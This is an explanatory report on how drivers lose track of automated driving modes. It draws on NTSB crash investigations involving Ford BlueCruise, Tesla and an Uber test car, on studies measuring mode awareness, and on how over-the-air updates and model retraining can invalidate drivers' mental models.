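This inference assumes the camera had read the work zone's speed signs. The car's map still gave the limit as 55 mph, and 20 mph above that would have allowed 75 mph. The NTSB's assumption is reasonable, since the signs were clearly visible and the car gives the camera priority over the map, but a basic setting still had to be inferred.

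### What the undisclosed limits add

Both Fords were travelling fast enough for the 65 mph rule to apply. The owner's manual did not mention the rule and gave only a general warning that cruise control "is not a crash warning or avoidance system".

The manual's description of emergency braking could have reinforced the wrong expectation. According to the manual, the system detects stationary vehicles at any speed up to the car's maximum, though it may perform worse at night. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this type to brake for a stationary vehicle in conditions like those of the two crashes. The NTSB called the manual's information "somewhat conflicting". A careful owner who read the manual could reasonably have concluded that at least one of the two functions would stop the car.

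Such an owner would know the mode but misunderstand what it does, which is the second of the three errors. The belief could also encourage distraction, because reading the navigation screen for a second and a half seems to carry little risk if the driver expects the car to brake for a stopped vehicle anyway. An undisclosed limit might therefore lead to behavior that an investigator later calls overreliance.

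However, there is no evidence that either driver had read those passages or had any particular belief about stationary vehicles. The San Antonio driver barely saw the Honda, so they are unlikely to have recognised it as an obstacle and left the car to deal with it. That is harder to rule out for the Philadelphia driver, whose eyes were facing forward. The NTSB cites research in which drivers saw a hazard but expected the automation to respond. Still, the phone and the alcohol are more likely explanations.

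The 65 mph rule may also have made little physical difference in Philadelphia, because even without it, cruise control would have had almost no time to slow the car. The sensors did not register the Elantra as a stationary vehicle until 0.4 seconds before impact, when it was about 49 feet away. The detection's confidence score was 0 on a scale of 0 to 5, and emergency braking requires a 5. In San Antonio, the module that should have stored the equivalent data recorded nothing about the crash.

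The rule therefore matters mostly because it could have changed what the drivers expected. A sober driver who knew about it would have had a good reason to look up more often. It is unknown whether knowing about it would have changed the San Antonio driver's behaviour, since the driver already knew from two recent alerts that they were looking away too long.

### How firm is the finding of overreliance?

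The NTSB ruled out inexperience with the car as a factor in the San Antonio crash. The driver had bought the car new, it had covered almost 12,000 miles, and the driver seemed knowledgeable about BlueCruise when speaking to Ford. This is good evidence that the driver understood the modes, but much weaker evidence that the driver knew the 65 mph rule, because thousands of miles behind moving vehicles would not have revealed it.

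The evidence is even weaker for the Philadelphia crash. The NTSB could not determine how much experience the driver had with the car, which was registered to someone with the same surname. Yet its report later states that unfamiliarity with the system's capabilities was not a factor in either crash, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

In each of its earlier investigations of Level 2 crashes, the NTSB also listed inattention or distraction stemming from overreliance on the automation as part of the probable cause. The first was a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016. The automation had been on for 37 minutes, and the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds in that time. Before a crash in Mountain View, California, in 2018, the driver was playing a game on a phone.

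In some of the other cases, the NTSB inferred disengagement from the driver's failure to react to an obvious hazard, an inference open to Dekker and Hollnagel's charge of circularity. The San Antonio camera provides better evidence because it recorded where the driver was looking, which would have shown distraction even without a crash.

The gaze record proves that the San Antonio driver was distracted, but the NTSB inferred that overreliance on BlueCruise was the reason. That explanation is plausible, given the two alerts and the driver's knowledge of the system. However, people also look at navigation screens when driving manually, and this driver might have done so just as much without BlueCruise. The car's data could not settle this, because its monitoring module stored gaze data only while BlueCruise was on.

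A federal investigation of Tesla may provide clearer cases of drivers missing a loss of function. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, expanded the investigation in March 2026 to about 3.2 million cars, after nine crashes, one of them fatal. The regulator is examining whether Tesla's software detects when glare or dust has reduced what the cameras can see, and whether it then warns the driver appropriately. If it finds that the cars gave no warning, even drivers who were watching the display would have had no signal that the cameras were impaired.

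### Katy, Texas: a fully pressed accelerator

In a 2026 Tesla crash, the driver's account of the automation conflicts with the car's data. According to the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a Model 3 with only the driver inside left a street in Katy, near Houston, at about 8:03 p.m. on 19 June and crashed into a house. Martha Avila, 76, died in her home.

Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla’s self-driving feature wasn’t to blame in crash* (2026) reports that the driver of a Tesla in a fatal Katy-area crash told police that the car's self-driving software was on. The software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, requires the driver to watch the road at all times. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, quoted in Covering Katy News' *NTSB Confirms Tesla Driver Overrode Full Self-Driving Before Fatal Katy-Area Crash*, states that "the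 driver manually overrode FSD (Supervised) by pressing the accelerator pedal to 100%". The car was going more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone when it crashed. Security footage shows it going straight at a junction where traffic has to turn right.

The data show how far the accelerator was pressed but not what the driver believed. A driver could press it that far to go faster, by mistaking it for the brake, or while unconscious. The AZB's *Tesla Crash* reports that the driver claimed to have lost consciousness, but investigators have not verified this. It also reports that investigators found searches on the driver's phone for phrases such as "Tesla FSD too timid". If so, the driver may have known well how the automation normally behaved and found it too cautious. The searches do not show what the driver intended or understood in the seconds before the crash.

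The driver's statement to police may also be less contradictory than it seems, because a driver can override automation without switching it off. In Ford's BlueCruise, for example, a driver can accelerate manually while the car continues to steer. A driver who had turned on the automation and never deliberately turned it off could sincerely say that it was on, even though they were controlling the speed themselves. In that case the driver would have been mistaken about who was responsible for what, which is mode confusion. But the statement could also be untrue, or the driver might have understood the override.

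The driver has a stake in the answer to this question. ABC13 Houston's *Driver charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into home, killing woman* (2026) reports the charge, which the authorities brought less than two weeks after the crash. The AZB blames the driver in its headline, but the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, which it expected to take 12 to 24 months, according to Bloomberg News' *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas*.

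### Tempe: changes that the operator could not see

An earlier crash shows what investigators can learn when a car records much more about itself. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo that drove itself while a paid operator sat behind the wheel to intervene if needed.

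According to the NTSB's 2019 report on the crash, the car's sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then repeatedly changed its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unidentified object. Each time it switched, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she would go next, and so kept failing to recognize that a person was steadily crossing the road.

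At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software determined that a collision was imminent. It then held back braking for one second, because Uber had added a delay to keep the car from reacting violently to false alarms. Ford gave a similar reason for its 65 mph rule. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while the test software was driving. The operator received no warning until 0.2 seconds before impact.

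The changing classifications were changes in the software's estimate of what was ahead. They were not state changes in the sense of a new configuration, because the same functions and rules applied throughout. The operator could not see that the estimate was unstable, and so had no sign that extra care was needed.

But the operator could probably have prevented the crash without knowing about the classifications, by watching the road as the job required. The NTSB found that the operator had instead been looking at a personal phone, which was streaming a television programme. It gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road because of this distraction. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and its poor supervision of its operators.

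The operator told investigators that they had been monitoring the car's own interface. A camera had filmed the operator's face during the trip, and the streaming company's records showed what the phone was playing. Without this evidence, the operator might have seemed to be struggling to understand the automation.

### Why crash data rarely show what the driver believed

The Fords recorded far less than Uber's test car, and their different recorders covered different parts of each trip.

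| Record | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Airbag module: speed, pedals and steering | Last 5 seconds | Last 5 seconds |
| Driver-monitoring module: gaze and one photograph | Last 5 seconds | Last 5 seconds |
| BlueCruise module: automation, warnings and detected vehicles | Nothing | Last 2 seconds |
| Data recorded every second and sent to Ford periodically | About 10 minutes, ending 5½ minutes before the crash | None of the trip |
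| Data sent to Ford when the monitoring status changed | Until 6 seconds before the crash | Until 23 seconds before the crash |

Investigators never found out why the BlueCruise data from the San Antonio crash was missing. Ford suggested a loss of power, but police video shows the car's hazard lights flashing after the crash, so it still had some power. In Philadelphia, the module recorded that the software had requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds before the crash, but not whether the driver received one.

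Investigators obtained most of this evidence only because Ford chose to record it and helped them extract it. US rules do not require cars to store data about partial automation. The NTSB wrote that without Ford's help, neither it nor the police could have established that BlueCruise was on.

Weeks can also pass before anyone looks for evidence. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash about two weeks later, from the driver's post in an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB contacted the company. By then a driver's memory of an icon or a chime may have faded or changed.

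National figures cannot fill these gaps. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes involving Level 2 automation to the US regulator, about 85% of the total, while Ford reported 35. Tesla learned of most of its crashes from data its cars sent automatically, whereas Ford had not designed its data programmes to detect such crashes. Differences in how well the systems work could also explain some of the disparity. The NTSB concluded that the regulator's database probably misses many Level 2 crashes. The database also cannot show what share of crashes involved mode confusion.

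Two crashes in autumn 2026 left similar gaps in the evidence. After a Tesla hit a parked police car in Fairfield, California, on 13 October, the driver reportedly said they had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on. Digital Trends notes that this statement was the main evidence that the automation was active. *Tesla confirms Autopilot or FSD activity in fatal Florida crash*, a UA.News article relaying a report by Electrek, reports that Tesla confirmed from its own data that its automation was on during a fatal crash in Naples, Florida, on 30 September. The company withheld the software version and its description of the crash as confidential. Without the version, outsiders cannot check whether a recent update had changed how the car behaved.

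Even a complete software record would not show what the driver believed, and the driver's behaviour can be ambiguous. In the San Antonio photograph, the driver's left eye appears closed and the right eye partly open, which could indicate either drowsiness or looking down. The gaze record indicates that the driver was looking down at the centre screen at that moment, and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue.

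Drivers' accounts can fill some of this gap, but people facing prosecution or a lawsuit have good reasons to say little. The San Antonio driver, through a lawyer, declined the NTSB's requests for an interview. Sincere accounts may also be wrong, because learning how the trip ended can lead drivers to reinterpret what they knew at the time.

The most informative data would show a driver acting on a belief about the car's mode before anything went wrong. For example, the San Antonio driver's hands returned to the wheel within two seconds. Another driver might press the hands-free button, fail to notice that the car has refused, and let go of the wheel. The NTSB has recommended that cars record such refusals, along with alerts and faults. An investigator who could match these records with data on the driver's hands and gaze would have much better grounds for distinguishing a driver who did not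 know the mode from one who knew it and looked away.

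## How often do drivers lose track of the automation, and how is this measured?

Crash investigators can rarely establish what a driver believed, but researchers can question drivers and watch them as the mode changes. Their results can't be combined into a single rate because the studies measured different errors, and each method can produce inaccurate counts. In a study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people drove a modified Volvo. Three were unsure of the mode after the car handed back control, and five took their hands off the wheel in a mode that required them to hold it. In a survey of 1,487 US car owners, 17% wrongly believed that their car had no adaptive cruise control, and 29% wrongly believed that it had no lane keeping assistance.

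### Four ways to measure a belief

Mode awareness is a mental state, so researchers have to infer it from what drivers say and do. Plum and Shi (2025) write in *Raising Awareness for Confusion* that they know of no standard test for it. Some researchers define mode awareness as knowledge of the active mode only, while others include knowledge of every mode the car has.

Researchers use questionnaires to ask drivers who is responsible for steering, speed or watching the road in a given situation. Questionnaires are cheap and can reach hundreds of people, but drivers may misread the questions. Their answers also reflect what they believe when they have time to think, which may differ from what they act on in traffic.

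Probes are questions put to the driver during a drive. Schwindt-Drews and Abendroth (2024), in *From Concept to Action*, propose pausing a driving simulator shortly before each change of automation level to question the driver, using Endsley's freeze-and-question test. They would compare the answers with what the driver knew about the car beforehand, because a driver may know, for example, that braking switches off cruise control but not realise they have just switched it off. The method needs a simulator because real traffic cannot be paused, and the questions may draw the driver's attention to the automation.

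On real roads, researchers can ask drivers to think aloud instead. This reveals when drivers are unsure, but those who are confidently wrong won't express any doubt.

Eye trackers record how often drivers look at the road or the mode icon, but a driver who knows the mode can look away just as often as one who does not. Looking at the icon does not prove understanding either, as Sarter and Woods found with pilots.

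Researchers can also count operating errors, such as pressing the wrong button, letting go of the wheel at the wrong time or reacting late to a takeover request. These errors matter most for safety, but they can have several causes. A late reaction, for example, may come from tiredness or inattention (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025, *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs*, a report from the Dutch research organisation TNO).

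Plum and Shi give the example of a driver at Level 2 who answers a text message from their spouse. The driver may think the car is at Level 3, where texting would be allowed, or may know the mode and decide the message matters more. Correct behaviour is ambiguous too, since a confused driver may do the right thing by chance or because the display prompted it.

A count of errors can therefore differ greatly from the number of confused drivers. Suppose 100 drivers are using a hands-on mode and 10 of them think it is hands-free. Eight of those 10 let go of the wheel. Of the 90 who know the mode, 18 also let go, perhaps to test the steering. An observer sees 26 drivers with their hands off, but only eight of them (31%) are confused. The observer also misses the two confused drivers who kept holding the wheel.

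In general, let *c* be the share of drivers who are confused, *p* the probability that a confused driver lets go, and *q* the probability that a driver who knows the mode lets go. Then:

share of hands-off drivers who are confused = *cp* / (*cp* + (1 − *c*)*q*)

Video of drivers' hands gives only the denominator of this fraction. Plum and Shi suggest that future research could estimate such probabilities, but their paper is an argument about method and contains no data. For now, they recommend combining measures. If a driver lets go of the wheel and also says that the mode doesn't require hands on it, confusion becomes a much more likely explanation. Van der Ploeg and colleagues agree that no single measure is enough, but note that combined methods take longer and are harder to use on a large scale.

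### Sixteen drivers on a Swedish highway

Kim and colleagues combined video, thinking aloud and interviews. In September 2022, 16 participants each drove for about 45 minutes on a highway in Gothenburg. They operated the car themselves in manual mode and at Level 2. At Level 3, a person hidden in the back seat drove while another person controlled the display. All the participants regularly drove cars with adaptive cruise control, and a researcher explained both automated modes to them before they set off.

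| Error | Times observed | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off Level 2 by accident | 6 | 3 |
| Tried to start Level 3 when it was unavailable | 19 | 15 or 4 |
| Took hands off the wheel at Level 2 | 11 | 5 |
| Kept hands on the wheel at Level 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Was unsure of the mode after a takeover request | 3 | 3 |

It is unclear how many drivers made the most frequent error, because the paper's table gives 15 and its text gives four. Either nearly all the drivers made it, most of them once, or a few repeatedly tried a button that did not work.

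The hands-off cases illustrate Plum and Shi's point. In two of the 11, the drivers' hands hovered near the wheel, which suggests they were testing the steering. In the other nine, the driver may have mistaken Level 2 for Level 3, misunderstood the instructions, or carried over a habit from Level 3. Keeping hands on the wheel at Level 3 is harmless and may only mean that the driver didn't trust the car.

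The clearest evidence of mode confusion is that three of the 16 drivers (19%) were unsure of the mode after a takeover request. Two of them had expected the car to return to Level 2, which they had been using before Level 3, but it returned to manual driving. The route was designed to produce eight takeover requests per driver, or 128 in total if everyone used Level 3 whenever the car offered it, and three cases in 128 is only about 2%. The rate of confusion therefore depends heavily on whether one counts drivers or takeover requests.

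The sample is also small. A result of three out of 16 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 4% to 46%, even if the drivers had been chosen at random, which they were not. Having researchers in the car may have made them more careful. The researchers had also told them not to brake or steer at Level 3, which ruled out some mistakes people might make in their own cars.

*Mind Over Matter* (Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson, 2025) analyses the same 16 drivers in more depth, so it is not independent confirmation. The researchers had tested two displays, one redesigned to make the driver's role clearer. Drivers made errors with both, and the researchers concluded that drivers' preconceptions were a major cause. Drivers took their hands off the wheel at Level 2 seven times with the redesigned display and four times with the other, but these numbers are too small to show which display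 was better.

### What 838 people expected to happen

A survey can cover many more transitions than a short drive. *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 838 people online, mostly in the United States and the United Kingdom. Respondents imagined using Level 2 or Level 3 automation and then braking, turning the wheel or pressing the accelerator. For each case, they said whether the driver or the car would then mainly control speed, distance and steering. The table gives the percentage who answered "the driver".

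| The driver's action | Speed (Level 2 / Level 3) | Distance (Level 2 / Level 3) | Steering (Level 2 / Level 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes | 87 / 83 | 85 / 74 | 77 / 52 |
| Turns the wheel | 46 / 43 | 47 / 43 | 94 / 85 |
| Presses the accelerator | 86 / 82 | 73 / 67 | 44 / 41 |

People mostly agreed about the function they had directly interfered with but split almost evenly on some of the others. On average, fewer than 3% of answers were "I don't know", so the disagreement did not come from people admitting they were unsure.

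The researchers compared the Level 2 answers with the owner's manuals of cars from nine brands. In all nine, cruise control stays on when the driver turns the wheel, so nearly half the respondents were wrong to think that steering would stop the car from controlling its speed and distance. A driver who believes this might steer onto a slip road and be surprised when the car doesn't slow down. The opposite mistake was rarer but potentially more dangerous. Braking switches off cruise control in all nine cars, yet about 13% of respondents thought the car would still control its speed afterwards. These drivers might tap the brake and then expect the car to keep its distance.

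For steering, the right answer often depended on the brand of car. Only five of the nine brands switch off steering assistance when the driver turns the wheel.

These answers are expectations and may not match what people would do on the road. Only 229 respondents had used both adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, and few had experience of Level 2 or 3. The wording may also have caused some of the disagreement. A driver who must keep their hands on the wheel could reasonably say they are "mainly" steering even while the car assists.

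### Owners who did not know what their car could do

Both of those studies told people which functions the car had. In *Do I have it?*, Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined whether owners knew which functions their own cars had. They recruited 1,487 people in the United States whose cars were from model year 2021 or later. A catalogue of factory equipment listed both adaptive cruise control and lane keeping assistance as standard on all of these cars, so anyone who said their car lacked either function was probably wrong.

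The error rates were 17.1% for cruise control and 29.4% for lane keeping. Yet slightly more owners were very or fully confident in their answer about lane keeping (77.5%) than about cruise control (73.4%). Owners who were confident and right often said they had used the function. Those who were doubtful and wrong were more likely to say they had never tried it or had received no information about it.

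The sample is large enough that chance explains little of these figures. However, every car had both functions, so an owner who answered "yes" to everything would get a perfect score, and the survey could not detect owners who believed their car had a function it lacked. If they rely on that function, this mistake could be more dangerous than not knowing about a function the car has. The respondents were also paid members of an online panel and younger than typical owners of new cars.

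Not knowing about a function may matter little if the function stays off, but matters more if it can act without the driver switching it on.

### Which error is most common?

These results don't show how the three errors rank in frequency, because no study here measured all of them in the same drivers. Mistaking the active mode happens during a drive, so its frequency depends on how long people drive and how often the mode changes. A driver may misunderstand what a mode does for years without acting on that belief, and the measured frequency of this error depends on which rules the researchers ask about. The Swedish drivers could hardly have been unaware of a function, because a researcher had just described the functions to them.

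The strongest evidence is that many drivers misunderstand their cars' rules or don't know all the cars' functions. Evidence on how often drivers mistake the active mode in everyday driving is weaker. The UK Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a review of 59 studies of Level 2 systems, also concludes that drivers have a limited understanding of their responsibilities and of what the systems can do. It calls for adequate samples, comparison groups and studies that follow drivers over time.

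### The transitions that cause most trouble

In the 838-person survey, respondents agreed most about takeover requests, with more than 90% saying that the driver would then control speed, distance and steering. They disagreed most about situations where the driver's own action affected one function and might leave the others running. Automation seems easier to understand when a takeover request returns all control to the driver than when some functions stay on without any notice.

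Drivers can know that they must take over without knowing how. TNO's researchers tested a BMW 740d near Düsseldorf that offered modes from Level 0 to Level 3. The two transitions they identified as most likely to cause confusion were from hands-on to hands-free driving within Level 2 and from Level 3 to manual driving.

The manual gave no specific instructions for changing to hands-free driving. The researchers, who had studied it closely, assumed from it that the car would switch automatically once conditions allowed. But on the road, the car displayed that hands-free mode was "ready" and switched only when the driver let go of the wheel.

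The car's Level 3 mode works in queues on approved motorways at up to 60 km/h, and the manual lists more than 30 conditions for using it, including that the road must be dry and the driver must not be wearing gloves. In one test, the queue began to speed up seconds after the mode started, and the car prompted the driver to take over. The driver understood the prompt but didn't know which action the car would accept, and pressed the accelerator to the floor. The car did not respond because, in line with a United Nations regulation, it accepts pedal input at Level 3 only if the driver is holding the wheel, and this driver was touching it too lightly.

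Few people seem to expect to make this mistake. When the survey asked how they would respond to a takeover request, 73% chose putting their hands on the wheel and 4% chose pressing the accelerator. The BMW driver pressed the accelerator, which seemed natural as the gap ahead opened. Other test drivers, who had no urgent need to speed up, took the wheel without trouble. These driving anecdotes come from a few researchers in one car, so they can show that the confusion is possible but not how common it is.

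Drivers also sometimes switch from Level 2 to manual driving by accident. The three Swedish drivers who did this by pressing a pedal noticed only after some time and didn't understand why it had happened. Kim and colleagues describe a 2020 on-road study in which drivers often noticed such changes from the car's speed, and missed an accidental deactivation despite a sound and a visual signal.

Drivers may also get more confused when a car has more than one level of automation. In a 2018 experiment by Feldhütter and colleagues, which Kim and colleagues cite, drivers made more mode errors when they alternated between Levels 2 and 3 than when they had only Level 2.

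### Does experience reduce the errors?

Drivers quickly learn to avoid some errors. In Sweden, all three cases of confusion after a takeover request happened the first time the driver received one. By the next request, the drivers had seen that the car returned to manual driving. But the drivers who had switched off Level 2 by accident did it again, because they had no indication of which action had caused it.

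Rare limits are harder to learn. Schwindt-Drews and Abendroth (2025), in *Mental Model Evolvement During Drivers’ First Experience with Conditionally Automated Driving Systems*, studied 29 people who had never used a Level 3 system. The participants used a real one, Drive Pilot, on a German motorway, which avoids the problem of simulated automation. They answered a questionnaire before receiving any information, after a short instructional video and after the drive.

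Schwindt-Drews and Abendroth scored the accuracy of people's beliefs about the system separately from their completeness, meaning how much of the system those beliefs covered. The video improved both. The drive improved accuracy further, as people better understood what they had experienced, but completeness fell as they began to forget what they had only been told, particularly limits that had not come up on the road. The study covers a single drive and measures what people reported knowing, so it cannot show whether the forgetting continues or affects how they drive.

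*Longer Term Exposure and Drivers Mental Models of ADAS Technology* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2022) found that new owners' understanding of adaptive cruise control improved over their first six months, mostly because they learned more about its limitations. This need not contradict the German result, because six months of driving exposes people to many more limits than one trip does, and adaptive cruise control is simpler than Drive Pilot.

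Drivers do not seem to learn which functions their car has just by using it for longer. In the survey of US owners, people who had used their car for more years were more confident about its functions but not measurably more accurate. Owners of newer models were more accurate: for lane keeping, accuracy rose from about 61% for 2021 cars to over 90% for 2025 cars. Mohammad and colleagues questioned each person only once, so they cannot tell whether newer cars make their functions clearer or attract buyers who know more about them.

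Experts in situation awareness can lose track of the automation too. Endsley kept a diary of six months of driving a Tesla Model S, and van der Ploeg and colleagues report that mode confusion was the most frequent problem. The automation lever sat just below the indicator lever, and several times the car sped up when Endsley meant to change lanes. One person's diary cannot give a general rate, but it shows that an expert can keep making mode errors for months.

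All these findings concern systems that stayed the same while people learned them, unlike a car whose software changes.

### From confusion to crashes

None of these studies measured whether confused drivers crash more often. The 16 Swedish drivers spent about 12 hours on the road in total, far too little to detect a difference in crash rates. The large surveys did not collect crash records. Van der Ploeg and colleagues deliberately ended their analysis where confusion occurs and did not estimate the harm that might follow. They also note that in three earlier on-road studies, including Endsley's, none of the observed confusion led to a hazard.

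Mohammad and colleagues cite two studies linking drivers' understanding of their assistance systems to how they drive. In a 2021 study, drivers with accurate mental models kept safer distances and responded faster in certain situations. In a 2020 study of everyday driving, people who were confident but misinformed about their systems made more lapses and errors. Both results make a link to crashes plausible, but neither study gives a crash rate.

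To establish a link between confusion about the automation and crashes, researchers would have to test how well many thousands of drivers understand their systems, then compare those drivers' crash rates per mile driven with the automation on. They would also have to separate the effects of confusion and inexperience, since people who misunderstand a system may have used it less.

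## What happens when an update changes a car its driver already knows?

An over-the-air update can make part of a driver's mental model wrong overnight, however well the driver knew the old version. The car downloads the software through its own mobile connection or the owner's wifi. Unless the owner has chosen automatic installation, the central screen usually shows a prompt to install it now or later. Installation takes from a few minutes to 90 minutes, according to Consumer Reports' *OTA Car Software Updates*, and the owner often cannot use the car during that time.

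*The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (2026) divides updates into firmware updates, which change the operating system and core software, and application updates, which change features such as navigation and the user interface. The type of update does not reliably indicate what a driver has to relearn. A firmware patch may not change how the car drives, while an application update that moves a warning to another corner of the screen can leave the driver looking in the wrong place.

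Updates can also change how a car drives. In 2018, Tesla shortened the Model 3's braking distances with an update after Consumer Reports' tests found problems. The Ford update described earlier added new steering manoeuvres. Other updates change when a car gives alerts or lets the driver use a mode. Some reset the owner's settings to their defaults, so a driver may lose a setting they chose long ago and no longer check.

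### What the release notes leave out

Drivers learn about these changes mainly from release notes, which can be very short. Michael Crossen, Consumer Reports' lead technician, complains that phrases such as "general improvements" leave owners guessing.

Tesla cars running Full Self-Driving (Supervised) use a cabin camera to check whether the driver is watching the road. Version 13.2.9, released in 2025, made those checks less strict, but its release notes didn't mention the change. Not Tesla App's *Tesla Confirms Reduced Driver Monitoring on FSD v13.2.9* reports that Ashok Elluswamy, a Tesla vice president, confirmed the change in a post on X.

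One reason to loosen the checks was that drivers had been switching the automation off to do simple tasks and then back on, which may be more dangerous than looking away briefly. But a driver who relied on the alert to bring their eyes back to the road, much as the Royal Majesty's officers relied on their alarm, could now look away for longer without realising it.

Longer notes are not always clearer. In Nelson Law's *Thoughts from the Driver’s Seat with Mike Nelson*, a lawyer who had just received Tesla's FSD Beta 10.69.2.2 worries that the technical jargon in its notes could affect drivers' understanding and safety. A website for Tesla owners published a plain-language version of the notes for a later release, Armstrong's *Tesla FSD Beta v11.3 Improvements Explained in Plain English*.

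A useful note for the example car might read: "Cruise control now brakes for stationary vehicles up to 75 mph. The previous limit was 65. Above 75, you must brake." It gives the new limit, the old limit and what the driver must do, without engineering terms.

### What drivers understand after an update

The most direct study of the problem is *Driver’s mental model assessment on ADAS after over-the-air updates* (2024), a University of Iowa dissertation by Jimin Kim (not the Kim of the Swedish highway study). Kim examined how well people understood new driver assistance systems and how confident they were in that understanding.

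Kim's first study looked at the effect of trying the new system. People who had tried a system that warns of collisions or intervenes to prevent them were more confident but understood it no better. Those who had tried a system that helps control the car understood it better but were not necessarily more confident.

A likely reason is that steering and speed assistance operates for most of a trip, while a collision system almost never acts, so drivers learn little about it from uneventful driving. If so, an update to emergency braking could leave drivers more confident in a function whose limits they have never seen.

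The second study looked at what people carry over from a familiar system to a new one. People tended to understand the new system better when it shared features with the familiar one, and to have more difficulty when features were inconsistent. Suppose an update to the example car swaps the colours of its two steering icons. An experienced driver would think they already know what green means, whereas a new owner would have to look it up.

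Kim's third study used an owner's manual to identify tasks in which a driver's mistake could be dangerous, such as monitoring the surroundings, and proposed design changes to guard against such mistakes. The findings from the first two studies concern understanding and confidence, so they do not show whether drivers who understood an update better also drove more safely.

Related work at Iowa, in partnership with Toyota, tried to identify which updates need explaining. In *A Network Analysis Approach to Quantifying Changes in ADAS from Over-the-Air Updates*, Gaspar, Carney and colleagues (2023) represented a driver assistance system as a network of connected components, including the driver. They compared the network for an adaptive cruise control system before and after an update, reasoning that drivers need education when the network changes a lot. The method might miss small changes that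 matter, because lowering a speed threshold from 65 to 60 mph could leave every connection in place.

StatePoint's *Understanding Your Car's Evolving Technology* (2024), a Toyota-sponsored article, reports that drivers do not necessarily need education about updates that require no action from them, such as those to automatic emergency braking. That advice seems inconsistent with Kim's result for collision systems. Drivers may rely on emergency braking even though they don't operate it. The two Ford crashes in 2024 happened in conditions where Ford would not have expected emergency braking to work.

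Some drivers learn what an update has changed by testing the car themselves. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's driver assistance for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* Some said that they used a new release in short bursts to find its limits, and some stopped using the automation for a while because of bugs in the release. Both habits show that these drivers expected an update to change the car. However, the participants came from online forums for Tesla owners, and 30% were engineers. A less engaged driver whose car updates overnight may not know there is anything to test.

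Single-session studies also cannot show how drivers adjust over months. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) calls for long-term studies that deliberately change what the car can do and check whether drivers recognise its new limits. It also calls for traceable software versions, so that researchers can connect a decline in drivers' readiness to the update that preceded it.

### How a more accurate system can lead to more mistakes

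An update can reduce a machine's errors and still increase the number its operator misses. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor whose software predicts which patients will return to hospital. The doctor has learned to trust its predictions for elderly patients and no longer checks them. A new version is right 98% of the time instead of 95%, but its remaining errors are among elderly patients, so the doctor is likely to miss them.

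They measure this risk with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

In a hypothetical set of 100 road situations, the example car's old software handles 80 correctly. Its driver has learned which 20 it gets wrong, always takes over in those, and leaves the other 80 to the car, so together they handle all 100. The manufacturer can then choose between two updates that each handle 85 correctly.

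| | Old version | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct among the 80 that the old version handled | 80 | 80 | 70 |
| Correct among the 20 that it failed | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| Correct by the car alone | 80 | 85 | 85 |
| Compatibility with the old version | – | 100% | 87.5% |
| Correct by car and driver together, before relearning | 100 | 100 | 90 |

After update B, the driver still steps in for the original 20 situations, although the car now handles 15 of them. The driver also still trusts the car in the 10 situations where it has started to fail. If *a* is the old version's accuracy and *C* is the compatibility score, the share that car and driver handle correctly is:

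1 − *a*(1 − *C*) = 1 − 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.9

This formula does not include the new version's accuracy, so even if update B fixed all 20 of the old failures, the car and driver together would stay at 90 until the driver discovered the 10 new failures.

A driver who never steps in does better with update B, because the total is then whatever the car achieves alone, which rises from 80 to 85. A driver who caught a third of the old failures breaks even. Anyone who caught more than that is worse off at first, so update B does the most harm to the drivers who knew the old version best. The example assumes that drivers never catch a failure they did not expect. Attentive drivers would catch some, which would reduce the loss.

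Bansal and colleagues tested the idea in a game where online workers judged 150 objects as defective or not, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Players earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 for accepting wrong advice. They could also have the answer computed for them, which earned nothing. Accepting all the advice therefore earned nothing on average, and players made money only by learning which objects the AI got wrong, such as blue squares.

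Halfway through the game, an update raised the AI's accuracy to 85%. Players did better if the update introduced no new errors. When it did introduce new errors, they did worse than players whose AI had not improved, because they had to relearn the AI's weaknesses. Their results later settled, but they learned the outcome of every decision immediately, which drivers do not.

### Do retrained systems fail in new places?

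Ordinary training doesn't specifically penalize an updated AI model for getting wrong what the old version got right. When Bansal and colleagues retrained simple prediction models on more data, accuracy rose in every case, but compatibility, the share of the old model's correct predictions that the new one also got right, was only between 40% and 76%. These figures probably overstate the problem for products, since the first version of each model was trained on just 200 examples and the second on 5,000.

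Their remedy is to penalise new errors more heavily during training:

total penalty = ordinary penalty + λ × penalty for errors on cases the old version got right

A larger λ makes the update more compatible. In tests, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but increasing compatibility further made the new version noticeably less accurate. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tailored the penalty to individual users and found a better trade-off on average, though the gain varied widely between users. For cars, this would mean giving different drivers different software, which would be harder to test and support.

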